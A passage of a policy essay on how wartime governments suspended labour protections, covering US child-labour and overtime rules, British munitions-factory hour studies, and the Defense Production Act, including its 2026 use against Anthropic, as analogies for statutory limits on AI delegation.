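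So New York widened its exemption in two of the ways the first section described, by issuing more permits and by broadening who could get one. Individual permits remained short-term throughout.

### Children at work

In 1941 officials were firmest about keeping protections for children, and those protections held for about a year. In 1942 several states that relaxed limits on women's hours expressly excluded anyone under 18. The exceptions made for children that year were mainly in trades that had always resisted regulation, such as farm work, street selling and bowling alleys.

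Beatrice McConnell of the federal Children's Bureau told the Chicago convention that 19 states had relaxed some rule for children under 16 in 1943, and 23 had done so for those aged 16 and 17. Six states passed general acts that allowed officials to modify labour standards for minors, and only New York's act set a minimum age of 16. Since the start of 1941 almost two-thirds of the states had lowered some standard for young workers. Many of the changes concerned school attendance, because farmers wanted children to work at harvest time.

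The number of Americans aged 14 to 17 with jobs rose from fewer than a million in April 1940 to about 2.5 million in April 1943, half a million of them under 16. It reached roughly 5 million that July, but this figure includes holiday jobs and is not comparable with the April counts. Some pupils worked a full eight-hour shift after school. McConnell called employment on this scale "a preventable war catastrophe".

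The changes in the law cannot explain all of this. The armed forces had taken millions of men, wages were high, and a 16-year-old could already work legally in most places. But the changes removed some obstacles when employers most wanted to hire children.

Federal law was relaxed much less. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a minimum age of 16 for factory work in firms that produced for interstate trade, and no state could waive it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics proceedings list two small wartime changes for children of 14 and 15. One let them cut pears, peaches and apricots in fruit-drying yards outside school hours. The other let them pack fresh fruit and vegetables until ten at night on non-school days, for at most eight weeks a year. A third change opened a few of the less dangerous logging and sawmill jobs to those aged 16 and 17.

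McConnell said that the Act had undoubtedly prevented an influx of younger children into factories. McConnell's bureau was responsible for the Act's child-labour rules, so some caution is due, but the claim is consistent with the state changes, many of which concerned farms, shops and places of amusement.

A separate law covering government contracts barred girls under 18 from such work but let boys start at 16. In November 1942, the Secretary of Labor lowered the minimum age for girls to 16 at the request of the Secretary of War. These younger girls could work no more than eight hours a day, only between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., and had to have a lunch break of at least half an hour.

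Contractors could ask for longer and later hours, up to nine a day and until midnight, within a 48-hour week. They needed the support of the agency that had placed the contract, evidence of a local labour shortage, and a state law that permitted the hours. By May 1945 the department had received 885 requests and granted 424, according to the Department of Labor's *Thirty-Third Annual Report of the Secretary of Labor* (1945). The Quartermaster Corps, which bought the army's general supplies, backed about half of the successful requests.

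Other employers broke the law. In the year to June 1945 federal inspectors found an estimated 10,000 minors working illegally under the 1938 Act, almost 90% more than the year before and more than five times the figure for 1943. On government contracts alone, about 900 firms paid damages for employing more than 35,000 minors. The department says it enforced the child-labour rules more strictly, which may explain part of the rise. But its budget had fallen and it inspected only about 45,000 establishments, down from 54,431 the year before, so the real increase could have been larger than the recorded one.

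### Why nobody had to suspend the 40-hour week

The 40-hour rule was still in force in the United States when the Second World War ended. In March 1942 a New Zealand newspaper, the Wanganui Chronicle, ran the headline *Forty-Hour Week Dropped in U.S.A* (1942), but the article reported only that someone had introduced a bill in Congress to suspend all laws and contracts providing for a 40-hour week.

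The Fair Labor Standards Act survived because it didn't cap adults' hours. It required employers to pay at least one and a half times the regular rate for each hour beyond 40 in a week. A worker who went from 40 hours to 48 worked 20% more hours for 30% more pay, and one who went to 60 worked 50% more hours for 75% more pay. Because the government was paying for most of the output and labour was scarce, many firms thought the extra hours were worth the higher pay. By the autumn of 1943, the average week in manufacturing was about eight hours longer than before the war.

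*The Impact of the War Upon Labor Law*, a law-journal article, found that even during the defence build-up, Congress had by the end of 1940 left most of the major labour statutes untouched or amended them only in trivial detail. Suspending the overtime rule later would have saved employers money without raising the number of hours anyone could legally work. It would also have threatened a bargain with the unions. The Department of Labor's *Thirty-First Annual Report of the Secretary of Labor* (1944) describes how unions had set aside many of their own work rules under agreements that employers would not exploit the sacrifice.

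In 1944–45 inspectors found that half the establishments they visited were breaking the rules on minimum wages or overtime, and they ordered $15 million in back pay for 450,000 workers. Inspectors may well have chosen firms they already suspected, so the rate across all employers was probably lower.

Requiring overtime pay also protects workers less than capping their hours does. Overtime pay gave workers a reason to accept long hours, and the army, the navy and several civilian agencies complained in a joint statement that plants were using heavy overtime to lure workers from one another. At the Chicago convention, an Arkansas official described a young father who went to work at a Detroit plant, took every hour and every Sunday it offered, and came home "a physical wreck". The federal hours law allowed the plant to ask for all of that time if it paid for it.

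The limits on AI delegation in New York and Montana did not let agencies pay to skip human review, so an agency in a hurry would have needed an exemption. If the rules had instead charged for each unreviewed decision, agencies could have skipped review in an emergency without an exemption, but a family refused a benefit would still have had no caseworker review its case.

### Germany, France and Japan

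Some other countries reportedly suspended their rules more broadly. In Germany, a law of 4 August 1914 let the authorities lift the limits on the work of women and young people for the duration of the war. French ministers reportedly told labour inspectors in the same month to stop insisting on the hours laws, which stayed on the statute book. By most accounts, Japan's government used a 1943 ordinance to set aside the Factory Act's main protections for women and young workers.

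These descriptions cover legal powers and instructions but don't include the number of factories or workers affected, so they cannot show that German or Japanese practice was worse than practice in the seven American states with no maximum. The German law may have worked partly through exceptions for individual firms, as Britain's emergency clause did. In France, the main change seems to have been in enforcement.

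### Who could refuse

Where the suspension was narrower, a firm needed permission to lengthen its hours, and the decision involved someone with a reason to refuse. Two of the five people on the Massachusetts committee represented wage earners, and the committee granted fewer than half of the first year's applications. The Department of Labor also granted fewer than half of the requests for longer hours for girls on government contracts, although each successful request needed the support of the agency waiting for the goods. In Ohio, by contrast, a taxi company could hire women drivers without asking for permission.

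New York's commissioner had the power to refuse but still released plants employing 229,000 women. The commissioner could not, however, lower the federal age limit for factory work or cancel federal overtime pay. Likewise, a state that relaxed its child-labour law in 1943 could let a 14-year-old work on a farm or in a bowling alley, but a factory that produced for interstate trade still could not employ the child before age 16.

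## Directing private industry: the Defense Production Act and its test on AI

Wartime governments gave permits to firms that applied for them, and also directed industry through orders that firms had not requested. Such an order mainly adds duties, but a firm cannot always obey it and meet all its other obligations. The laws behind these orders therefore usually release the firm from some of those obligations.

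### Controlled establishments in 1915

In July 1915, a month after Regulation 6A, the British Parliament passed the Munitions of War Act. It let the Minister of Munitions declare a private factory a controlled establishment. The declaration limited the owner's profits and suspended any rule, practice or custom "not having the force of law" that restricted production or employment.

These were mostly union rules. Engineering unions had reserved skilled jobs for men who had served an apprenticeship, kept women and unskilled men off certain machines, limited overtime and excluded non-members from some workshops. In controlled establishments these rules lapsed for the duration of the war, in return for a pledge to restore them. Anyone who urged fellow workers to keep following the old rules committed an offence. The Act also banned strikes and lockouts, made arbitration compulsory and made it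 very hard for a worker to leave without the employer's consent. The courts later read "munitions" so broadly that the Act covered textile workers and dockers.

The minister's declaration suspended only a factory's private rules, those "not having the force of law", such as the custom that only an apprenticed man could run a particular lathe. If a woman then took over the lathe, the Factory Acts still limited her hours, and her employer needed a separate order to exceed them.

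### What counts as national defence

The main American law for directing industry is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. Congress let four of its seven original titles expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Those four had let the president requisition property, set ceilings on prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and property loans. The expired powers over labour were the ones that most resembled those in the Munitions of War Act.

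The remaining powers all depend on the meaning of "national defense". In 1950 the term covered the armed forces, atomic energy and other agencies substantially concerned with defence. The Act now defines it as "programs for military and energy production or construction", plus military and infrastructure aid to other countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space "and any directly related activity". It also includes preparing for emergencies and protecting or restoring critical infrastructure. A power station can therefore qualify in peacetime, as can a vaccine factory during an epidemic.

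Presidents of both parties have used this breadth. Joe Biden used the Act to support clean energy technologies, and Donald Trump has used it for coal and gas. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* of "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, the environmental lawyer Dan Farber (2026) mischievously suggests that a truly socialist president would do well to read the Act carefully.

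This is the kind of redefinition described in the first section, but Congress did most of it in peacetime. Regulation 6A took ten months of war, whereas the American definition grew over about six decades. A president facing a major war will start with a definition that already covers much of the civilian economy.

### What each power can override

The Act's powers differ greatly in how far they can release a firm from its other obligations.

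| Power | What the government can do | What it can set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Put its own order ahead of a firm's other orders | Delivery dates promised to other customers |
| Compelled contracts and allocation | Make a firm accept a contract, and control who receives goods and services | A firm's freedom to choose its customers and, perhaps, some terms of sale |
| Finance | Lend, guarantee loans, subsidise and promise to buy | No other law |
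| Information gathering | Require firms to report on their business | A firm's freedom to keep that information from the government |
| Voluntary agreements | Bring competitors together to plan production | Antitrust law, for conduct within an approved agreement |
| Liability shield (section 707) | Nothing directly | Damages and penalties for what a firm does to comply |

Priority orders under the Act are routine. If a company makes circuit boards for both a hospital supplier and the army, and the army places an order with an official priority rating, the hospital supplier has to wait and cannot recover damages for the resulting delay. During the Vietnam War, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because it did military work first. In 1976, an appeals court overturned Eastern's jury award and held that the Act could excuse the delay even where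 officials had asked for priority informally.

The powers to compel contracts and allocate goods go further, and the courts have hardly tested them. They let the president "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by any firm he finds capable. According to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the government used allocation to ration metals such as copper and aluminium during the Korean War but has barely used it since. To issue an order under these powers, the president must think it necessary or appropriate for national defence. To control how a material reaches civilians, he must also find that it is scarce and essential, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise cause appreciable hardship in the civilian market.

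Section 707 of the Act matters most for safety rules. It protects a person from damages or penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1996 the Supreme Court considered the 707 claims of companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the army and had settled claims from veterans. It held that the section provides a defence against liability but does not oblige the government to reimburse a firm that has already paid.

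"Directly or indirectly" is broad, but "compliance" narrows it. An order for 10,000 circuit boards by June does not require anyone to take the guards off the machines. If a manager removes them to meet the deadline and a worker loses a finger, the company might argue that the injury resulted indirectly from the order. The worker's lawyer would reply that the company could have met the deadline with the guards on, or at least asked the government for more time.

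The same reasoning would apply to a limit on AI delegation. Suppose the law required an electricity company to keep staff who could take control of the grid from an AI system, and the government ordered the company to give priority to a missile factory. The company could normally supply the factory and keep the staff. It would have a stronger case for dropping the staff if the order required it to change the supply faster than any person could supervise.

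Unlike a British emergency order, an order under the DPA need not state how far it releases a firm from a safety rule. The rule stays in force, and the firm learns how much protection it has only if someone sues it or an agency tries to fine it. A careful firm may therefore obey the rule anyway, while a less careful one may treat the order as a general excuse.

### The meatpacking order of April 2020

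The best-known dispute over the Act and workplace safety began on 28 April 2020, when President Trump signed an executive order that declared meat and poultry essential under the Act and gave the Secretary of Agriculture power over their supply. Covid-19 outbreaks had closed several of the largest American meat plants. The order required the secretary to ensure that processors "continue operations consistent with the guidance" of the federal health and workplace-safety agencies.

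The order did not suspend any safety law, and the secretary apparently never issued a binding production order to an individual plant. But on the day of the president's order, Labor Department officials announced that state and local authorities should not close plants that followed the federal guidance. That guidance recommended measures such as spacing workers apart and screening them for symptoms, though much of it was advice that plants could adapt. The officials also said they would consider good-faith efforts when enforcing safety rules and might support employers whom workers sued.

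Employees of a Smithfield plant in Milan, Missouri, had already asked a federal judge to make the company protect them better. The judge dismissed the case a week after the executive order and left the matter mainly to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose parent department was then promising leniency.

Families of workers who died after outbreaks at Tyson plants sued in state courts. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court, arguing that it had kept the plants open under federal direction. Two appeals courts rejected this argument, in 2021 for a plant in Iowa and in 2022 for plants in Texas. They found that federal officials had encouraged Tyson to keep operating but had not directed it in the way the law required. Some of the infections also occurred before the president signed any order. The rulings settled only which court would hear the cases, not whether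 section 707 would protect a plant that obeyed a real production order.

OSHA still enforced the law. In September 2020 it proposed fining Smithfield $13,494, the maximum for a single violation, over a South Dakota plant where nearly 1,300 workers had caught the virus and four had died. The fine was too small to change how a company of that size behaved.

So the order probably freed the meat companies more in practice than in law. It made local health departments less likely to close a plant and came with a promise of gentler inspection. This resembles the lapsed enforcement in Britain in 1914. The companies had also sought the order. A House investigation found in 2022 that Tyson's lawyers had drafted a proposed version, which the industry's lobby group passed to officials before the president signed his own version.

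### Missiles, pipelines and petrol in 2026

On 11 June 2026 Trump used the Act for its original purpose. He found that limited capacity and fragile supply chains in the munitions industry "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" (Federal Register, 2026). The finding gave the Secretary of War authority to arrange voluntary agreements among companies, which the law allows only when such a threat may exist (Reuters, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, in The Jerusalem Post).

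Competitors that jointly decide which of them will make a scarce component normally risk prosecution under antitrust law. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, told an audience that the agreements would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude". *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reports that he had wanted this for nine months. The relief is limited to antitrust law and munitions, and does not extend to workplace safety. The Secretary of War must also consult the antitrust authorities and get the Attorney General's approval before bringing the companies together.

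The energy measures of 2026 cover far more of the economy but release firms from much less. On 20 April Trump signed memoranda on the electricity grid, large energy projects, natural gas, coal and petroleum, all under section 303, which lets the government buy products in advance or subsidise new capacity. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the president must normally find that the product is essential to national defence and that industry cannot meet demand in time without help.

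The petroleum memorandum, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), relies on a national energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025. S&P Global reports that the series of memoranda it belongs to used that emergency to waive some of the Act's standard requirements. For example, section 303 projects to fix a single industrial shortage ordinarily need an act of Congress if their combined cost exceeds $50 million. The emergency mainly released the government itself from checks on its own spending.

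Trump said on 22 October that the government would spend $150 million under the Act to raise petrol and diesel production. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) described this as an effort to lower prices. A few days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had announced support for a refinery in Texas, which he said would help both motorists and the military. Other projects had less obvious military value. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power stations and $42 million towards a gas pipeline to New York, where state officials have opposed the project.

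The pipeline shows the limit of this power. A subsidy can make a project affordable, but it does not provide a state permit or excuse the builder from state safety rules. Calling petrol a defence product therefore does not exempt a refinery from other laws. But it does make later compulsory orders to refineries easier to justify, because a president could cite an official finding that their output was essential.

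### A law that keeps almost expiring

Most of the DPA has an expiry date, which Congress has moved at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. Congress then revived them until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The briefing's 2026 update records a further extension to 30 September.

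The latest extension came in a stopgap budget, which moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The House passed the Senate's bill, including the DPA extension, by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September (ASA, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, 2026). The president signed it the next day (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026). By early December Congress had apparently not extended the Act again.

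*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026), proposed in June, would extend the Act for longer, to 2031. A House committee had already voted 41 to 0 in April for a broader bill with the same date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That bill would make the Act's strongest powers, priority orders and compelled contracts, harder to use by allowing them only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also widen the purposes of those powers by giving public health more weight in the definition of national defence.

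Section 707, the liability shield, and section 708, which covers voluntary agreements, release firms from other laws and are exempt from the Act's expiry clause. If Congress does not act by 11 December, the president will lose the power to issue new priority orders, but firms will keep their protection for what they did under the old ones.

### The Pentagon's terms and Anthropic's

In February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act to remove a limit that a private company, Anthropic, had set on its AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The second prohibition was much like a limit on AI delegation, because it reserved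 decisions to kill for people.

The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. Hegseth called these concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

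Both positions had merit. A military cannot easily plan operations when a supplier might object to lawful ones, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how wars are fought. But Anthropic knew its model's failures better than the Pentagon did, and its restriction was weaker than a veto. The court found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce through the software, and that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

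On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a vendor on security grounds, or use the DPA to compel it to comply. The two threats relied on opposite claims about Claude, that it was dangerous to the military and that it was essential to it. A defence official quoted in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* came close to admitting that it was essential: "we need them and we need them now".

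### Dropping the contract terms or retraining the model

Accounts of the DPA threat differ on what Hegseth would have demanded. The court describes a threat to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. Axios reports a plan to make the company adapt the model itself, "without any safeguards". The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued that the law treats the two demands very differently.

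If the Pentagon wanted only to delete the contract terms, its lawyers could argue that Claude would remain the same product. The president can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, which might include requiring the seller to drop its usage policy. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of what it sold, and that nobody had ever bought Claude without them. Federal regulations normally let a firm reject a priority order for something it does not supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thought neither argument was decisive, but that the breadth of the allocation power favoured the government.

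The facts that later came out in court probably help the government a little more. Anthropic already gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave commercial customers and had offered to loosen them again, which makes it harder to argue that a usage policy is inseparable from the product. But it had kept the two disputed restrictions throughout.

Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the Act does not clearly let the government order a firm to invent one. The government could reply that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But courts have recently been sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers under ambiguous statutes. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech, if its choices about how its model responds count as editorial decisions.

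Rozenshtein compares this demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on a very general law about court orders, whereas the DPA explicitly lets the president compel companies, so the Pentagon would have had a stronger case. Even so, compelling a firm to make a different product goes much further than compelling it to sell the one it already makes.

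The Pentagon might not have needed to win this argument. The Act carries criminal penalties, so a company would probably have obeyed under protest while asking a court to intervene. A credible threat can also lead a company to change its terms even if the government never issues an order that a court could review. By then other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had done so for classified work.

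### Exclusion instead of compulsion

Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the government chose to exclude the company. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. He made a formal supply chain determination on 3 March. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and prohibited other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An order of 6 March gave officials at most 180 days to remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems.

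Hegseth had used two separate statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on nearly every claim. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had exceeded its legal powers. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but not that it could ban contractors from unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

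The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, sided with the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, the institute's Joel Thayer (2026) argues that the court gave too little weight to "operational uncertainty" when an essential AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

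The appeals court in Washington was more deferential, at least about the Pentagon's own systems. In April, with American forces fighting Iran, it refused to suspend the determination while the case continued. In their order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial control of how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that they upheld the determination on 25 September.

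The vote was two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's information systems posed a security risk, whether the department or its contractors used it there. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November.

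The two rulings are more compatible than they seem. Under the first, the government broke the law by extending a military dispute to a contractor's civilian business, while under the second, it acted lawfully by excluding Claude from the military's own systems. Together they roughly limit the Pentagon's power over its suppliers to military matters, though the case in Washington could still change that. The government also did not fully break off commercial relations with Anthropic. The California court noted that officials continued negotiating immediately after the ban and by August were discussing possible uses of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

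### A company's terms are not public law

Anthropic's restrictions were contract terms, not legislation, and bound only its customers, so the dispute is poor evidence about whether a president could suspend a statutory limit on AI delegation. The closest wartime parallel is the union rule about who could run a lathe. That rule also lacked the force of law, and a minister could suspend it with a single declaration. Hegseth's threat was an attempt to do something similar to one company.

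The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing all *lawful* uses. If Congress had prohibited lethal autonomous weapons, that clause would not have permitted them, and the Pentagon would have had to ask Congress for an exemption instead of arguing with a supplier. A statute would also have bound Anthropic's competitors, so the Pentagon could not have avoided the restriction by switching to a company that had dropped it. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set the rules for military AI, and that clear rules might have prevented the confrontation.

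A statutory limit would not be completely safe from the DPA. The Act gives the president no general power to suspend other federal laws, and a court would probably expect a production order to leave a specific limit on AI in force. But section 707 might still protect a firm that broke the limit because it could not otherwise obey the order. State laws are more exposed, because a valid federal order overrides a state rule that conflicts with it. A production order could therefore have displaced the state limits that New York and Montana considered, wherever a firm could not obey both.

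## Why hour limits returned before the war ended

In September 1916, while British troops were still fighting on the Somme, the Home Office brought women in munitions factories back to about 60 hours a week. Officials had come to believe that very long weeks added little to shell output and sometimes reduced it.

In 1893, two decades before the war, William Mather cut the week at a Salford ironworks from 53 hours to 48 and judged the trial a success. The government shortened hours at its own works, including Woolwich Arsenal, but most private employers found reasons to doubt Mather's result, as the economist John Pencavel recounts in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014).

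### The Health of Munition Workers Committee

In September 1915 David Lloyd George, the Minister of Munitions, appointed the Health of Munition Workers Committee to advise on fatigue, hours and health in munitions factories. Sir George Newman, a doctor, chaired it, and its members included medical researchers, factory inspectors and a Labour MP. They visited factories and took evidence from employers, union officials and workers. When the United States entered the war in April 1917, its government began reprinting the Committee's papers, starting with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories* (1917).

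The Committee's first paper, in November 1915, dealt with Sunday work and used almost no statistics. Many employers said that seven days' labour produced only six days' output. The best figures came from one firm's heavy machine shop, which had cut its scheduled week from 78½ hours to 65½. The men had averaged only 59½ hours a week in the six months before the change, because they missed so much time, and they averaged 60 in the three months after it.

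Most employers disliked Sunday work, but they had urgent orders to fill and many of their workers wanted the double pay. The Committee warned that the government might have to restrict all controlled establishments at once, because competition made it hard for one firm to act alone. Some employers already thought that cutting Sunday work would help production, but they needed a rule before they could do it.

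In January 1916 the Committee proposed a ceiling of 65 to 67 hours a week for men and 60 for women. The figure for women was the pre-war legal limit outside the textile trades. The Committee did not yet have enough data to say how long a working week would produce the most output.

### Measuring output at the lathe

Horace Vernon, an Oxford physiologist, collected much of the missing data. He used records from large munitions works that paid piece rates, so he could compare what people produced with the hours they worked, which were often much shorter than their scheduled hours. His main group was 100 women who turned aluminium fuse bodies on lathes. He left out beginners and anyone who had done the job for fewer than 15 of the 24 weeks he studied.

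In the six weeks before Christmas 1915, these women worked 68 of about 75 scheduled hours a week. The factory then shortened the schedule, and for eight weeks from late February they worked just under 60 hours a week. They produced 23% more per hour and 8% more per week than they had before Christmas.

Vernon checked whether something other than shorter hours had made the workers faster. If practice were the cause, the newer workers should have improved more than the experienced ones, but the two groups' hourly output stayed within about 1% of each other. The factory had not changed the tools, the machines or the alloy. Vernon also had a small comparison group from an earlier summer, when 17 of the women worked shorter weeks than 14 others and ended up producing 18% more per hour. The difference disappeared once both groups worked the same long hours.

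The Committee's best-known result came later, from following nearly 100 women over about 13 months as their actual working week fell from 66 hours on seven days to 45 hours on six. Their weekly output rose by 9%, according to Andrews and Hobbs, so they produced about 60% more per hour. The Committee concluded that on moderately heavy lathe work a 50-hour week yielded as much as a 66-hour week, and considerably more than a 77-hour week.

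Vernon's *Industrial Fatigue and Efficiency* (1921) reports a longer series on women doing this job, covering 93 weeks. Weekly output rose 13% as the hours actually worked fell from 66 to 47½ a week. Moving from a 12-hour to a 10-hour day did not change weekly output, and the whole increase followed the end of Sunday work.

Other jobs responded differently, and the pattern depended on who or what set the pace.

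| Work on fuses | How far workers could speed up | Actual weekly hours | Change in weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men cutting screw threads by hand | Without limit | 58.2 to 50.4 | Up 19% |
| Women turning fuse bodies on lathes | To a limited extent | 66.0 to 47.5 | Up 13% |
| Women milling screw threads on semi-automatic machines | For a fifth of the time | 64.9 to 48.1 | Down 1% |
| Youths boring caps on semi-automatic machines | Not at all | 70.6 to 54.5 | Down 7% |

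Even the youths produced only 7% less when they worked 23% fewer hours, because they left their machines idle less often. The lathe workers took about 90 minutes of unofficial breaks on a 12-hour day, but 65 minutes on a 10-hour day. Shorter weeks also came with less sickness. Men at one government ordnance factory lost 7% of their time to illness on a 63½-hour week and 4% on a 54-hour week.

### Why managers had not noticed

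The benefits of shorter hours took months to appear. After the lathe workers moved to a 10-hour day, their hourly output did not improve for four weeks, and it took 14 weeks to settle at its new level. After Sunday work ended, it took 17 weeks. A manager who tried shorter hours for a month would have seen production fall and gone back to the old timetable.

The early results of overtime misled managers in the opposite direction. Vernon cites the Zeiss optical works in Germany, where men on a nine-hour day once worked an extra hour to earn money for Christmas. The additional output began to shrink within a week and had practically vanished by the third or fourth week. Anyone who judged by the first few days would have thought that overtime worked. British manufacturers lengthened hours in 1914 to meet an emergency they expected to be short, and that may have been the right choice for a short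 emergency.

### Kent's experiments on the length of the day

Stanley Kent, a professor of physiology at Bristol, carried out separate experiments for the Home Office. Kent's first report, in August 1915, mainly described tests for detecting fatigue. The second, in September 1916, compared working days of 8, 10 and 12 hours in factories making war equipment. Kent found that a worker could produce more in 10 hours than in 12, and that a worker on an eight-hour day could outproduce an equally able worker on a 12-hour day. One group raised its total output by more than 5% when its day became 16½% shorter.

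Another of Kent's results is less impressive than it looks. A group's average rate of output rose from 262 to 276 when its working day fell from 12 hours to 10, and to 316 when it fell to eight. If these are hourly rates, the group worked 21% faster on the eight-hour day than on the 12-hour day, but it would have needed to work 50% faster to produce as much per day.

Kent's samples could also be very small. Vernon reprints some figures for four girls who wound bobbins for nine days. One girl's rate in the last two hours of the day was 164 on one evening and 301 on the next. Vernon's own studies deserve much more weight because they had up to 100 workers and many months of records.

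### From findings to orders

The authorities cut Sunday work first. In January 1916 an interdepartmental committee on hours secured a weekly rest period for women in explosives factories that ran continuously. It soon stopped nearly all Sunday work by women and young persons in the government's own shell factories. In April 1917 the authorities abolished almost all Sunday work, including men's, in government and controlled munitions plants.

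The same committee drafted the general order that the Home Office issued on 9 September 1916, after long criticism from all the departments that bought military supplies. The order covered controlled establishments and government factories and offered them three timetables:

- **Three shifts:** no shift could exceed 10 hours, and each worker had a weekly rest day.
- **Two shifts:** a worker could do at most six shifts and 60 hours a week.
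- **Day work:** the limit was again 60 hours a week, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., with up to 12 hours on any one day.

Women repairing naval ships in an emergency could work 65 hours. From 1 October any other munitions factory that wanted longer hours needed a special order, which the Home Office promised to consider only in exceptional cases, and most civilian factories went back to the Factory Act limits. The national-interest condition mentioned earlier followed on 3 October and let officials refuse longer hours that would reduce output.

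When the Home Office issued the order, it had a year of testimony and Vernon's report of August 1916, in which the lathe workers were still doing nearly 60 hours. It cannot have relied on the fall from 66 hours to 45, because the investigators had almost certainly not finished those observations. Later evidence pointed to a lower limit, and in 1917 the Committee said that for some work the week could usefully be cut to between 50 and 55 hours, but officials did not act on this during the war. They only restored the peacetime limit, which suggests that the old statute influenced the number at least as much as the new science did.

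Many factories went further on their own. In 1917 inspectors surveyed 177 munitions factories in south-east England, which employed 27,000 people. Only five of the factories worked more than 60 hours a week, and 78 worked 55 or fewer. The Chief Inspector of Factories reported for 1918 that no women or young persons were working beyond the Act's ordinary weekly limit, and that women's Sunday work had "practically ceased".

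A woman labour leader had declared in July 1917 that "the factory act was in ruins". The inspectorate had reason to describe conditions favourably, as it had in 1915, and its "no women" is probably too strong. But its general claim fits the Ministry of Munitions' figures from November 1917, when women munitions workers averaged 52 to 54 hours a week, plus one to four hours of overtime.

### Women's night work did not stop

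Before the war Britain had joined an international convention against night work by women, but officials let factories ignore the ban until the armistice. Night work increased after 1916 as more plants began to run round the clock, and inspectors sometimes approved night shifts of 12½ or 13 hours, including meals.

The Committee called women's night work undesirable but, for the time being, inevitable. It reported that night workers slept badly by day, struggled to eat proper meals at night, and often had poor lighting and supervision. But it preferred shifts to overtime, because shifts kept the machines running without exhausting the workers, even though this put more women on nights.

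The output figures also gave the Ministry no reason to restore the ban. The Committee's interim report, reprinted in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industrial Efficiency and Fatigue in British Munition Factories* (1917), found that workers who alternated between day and night shifts produced about as much at night as by day, and that only permanent night work lowered output. Pencavel found that one set of women, who changed shifts every week, made about 9% more shells per hour at night.

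Night work is the clearest test of why the other limits returned. The government restored protections whose suspension was reducing shell production, but not the ban on night work, which would have left machines idle for part of every day. Suspending limits on AI delegation may or may not reduce output in the same way.

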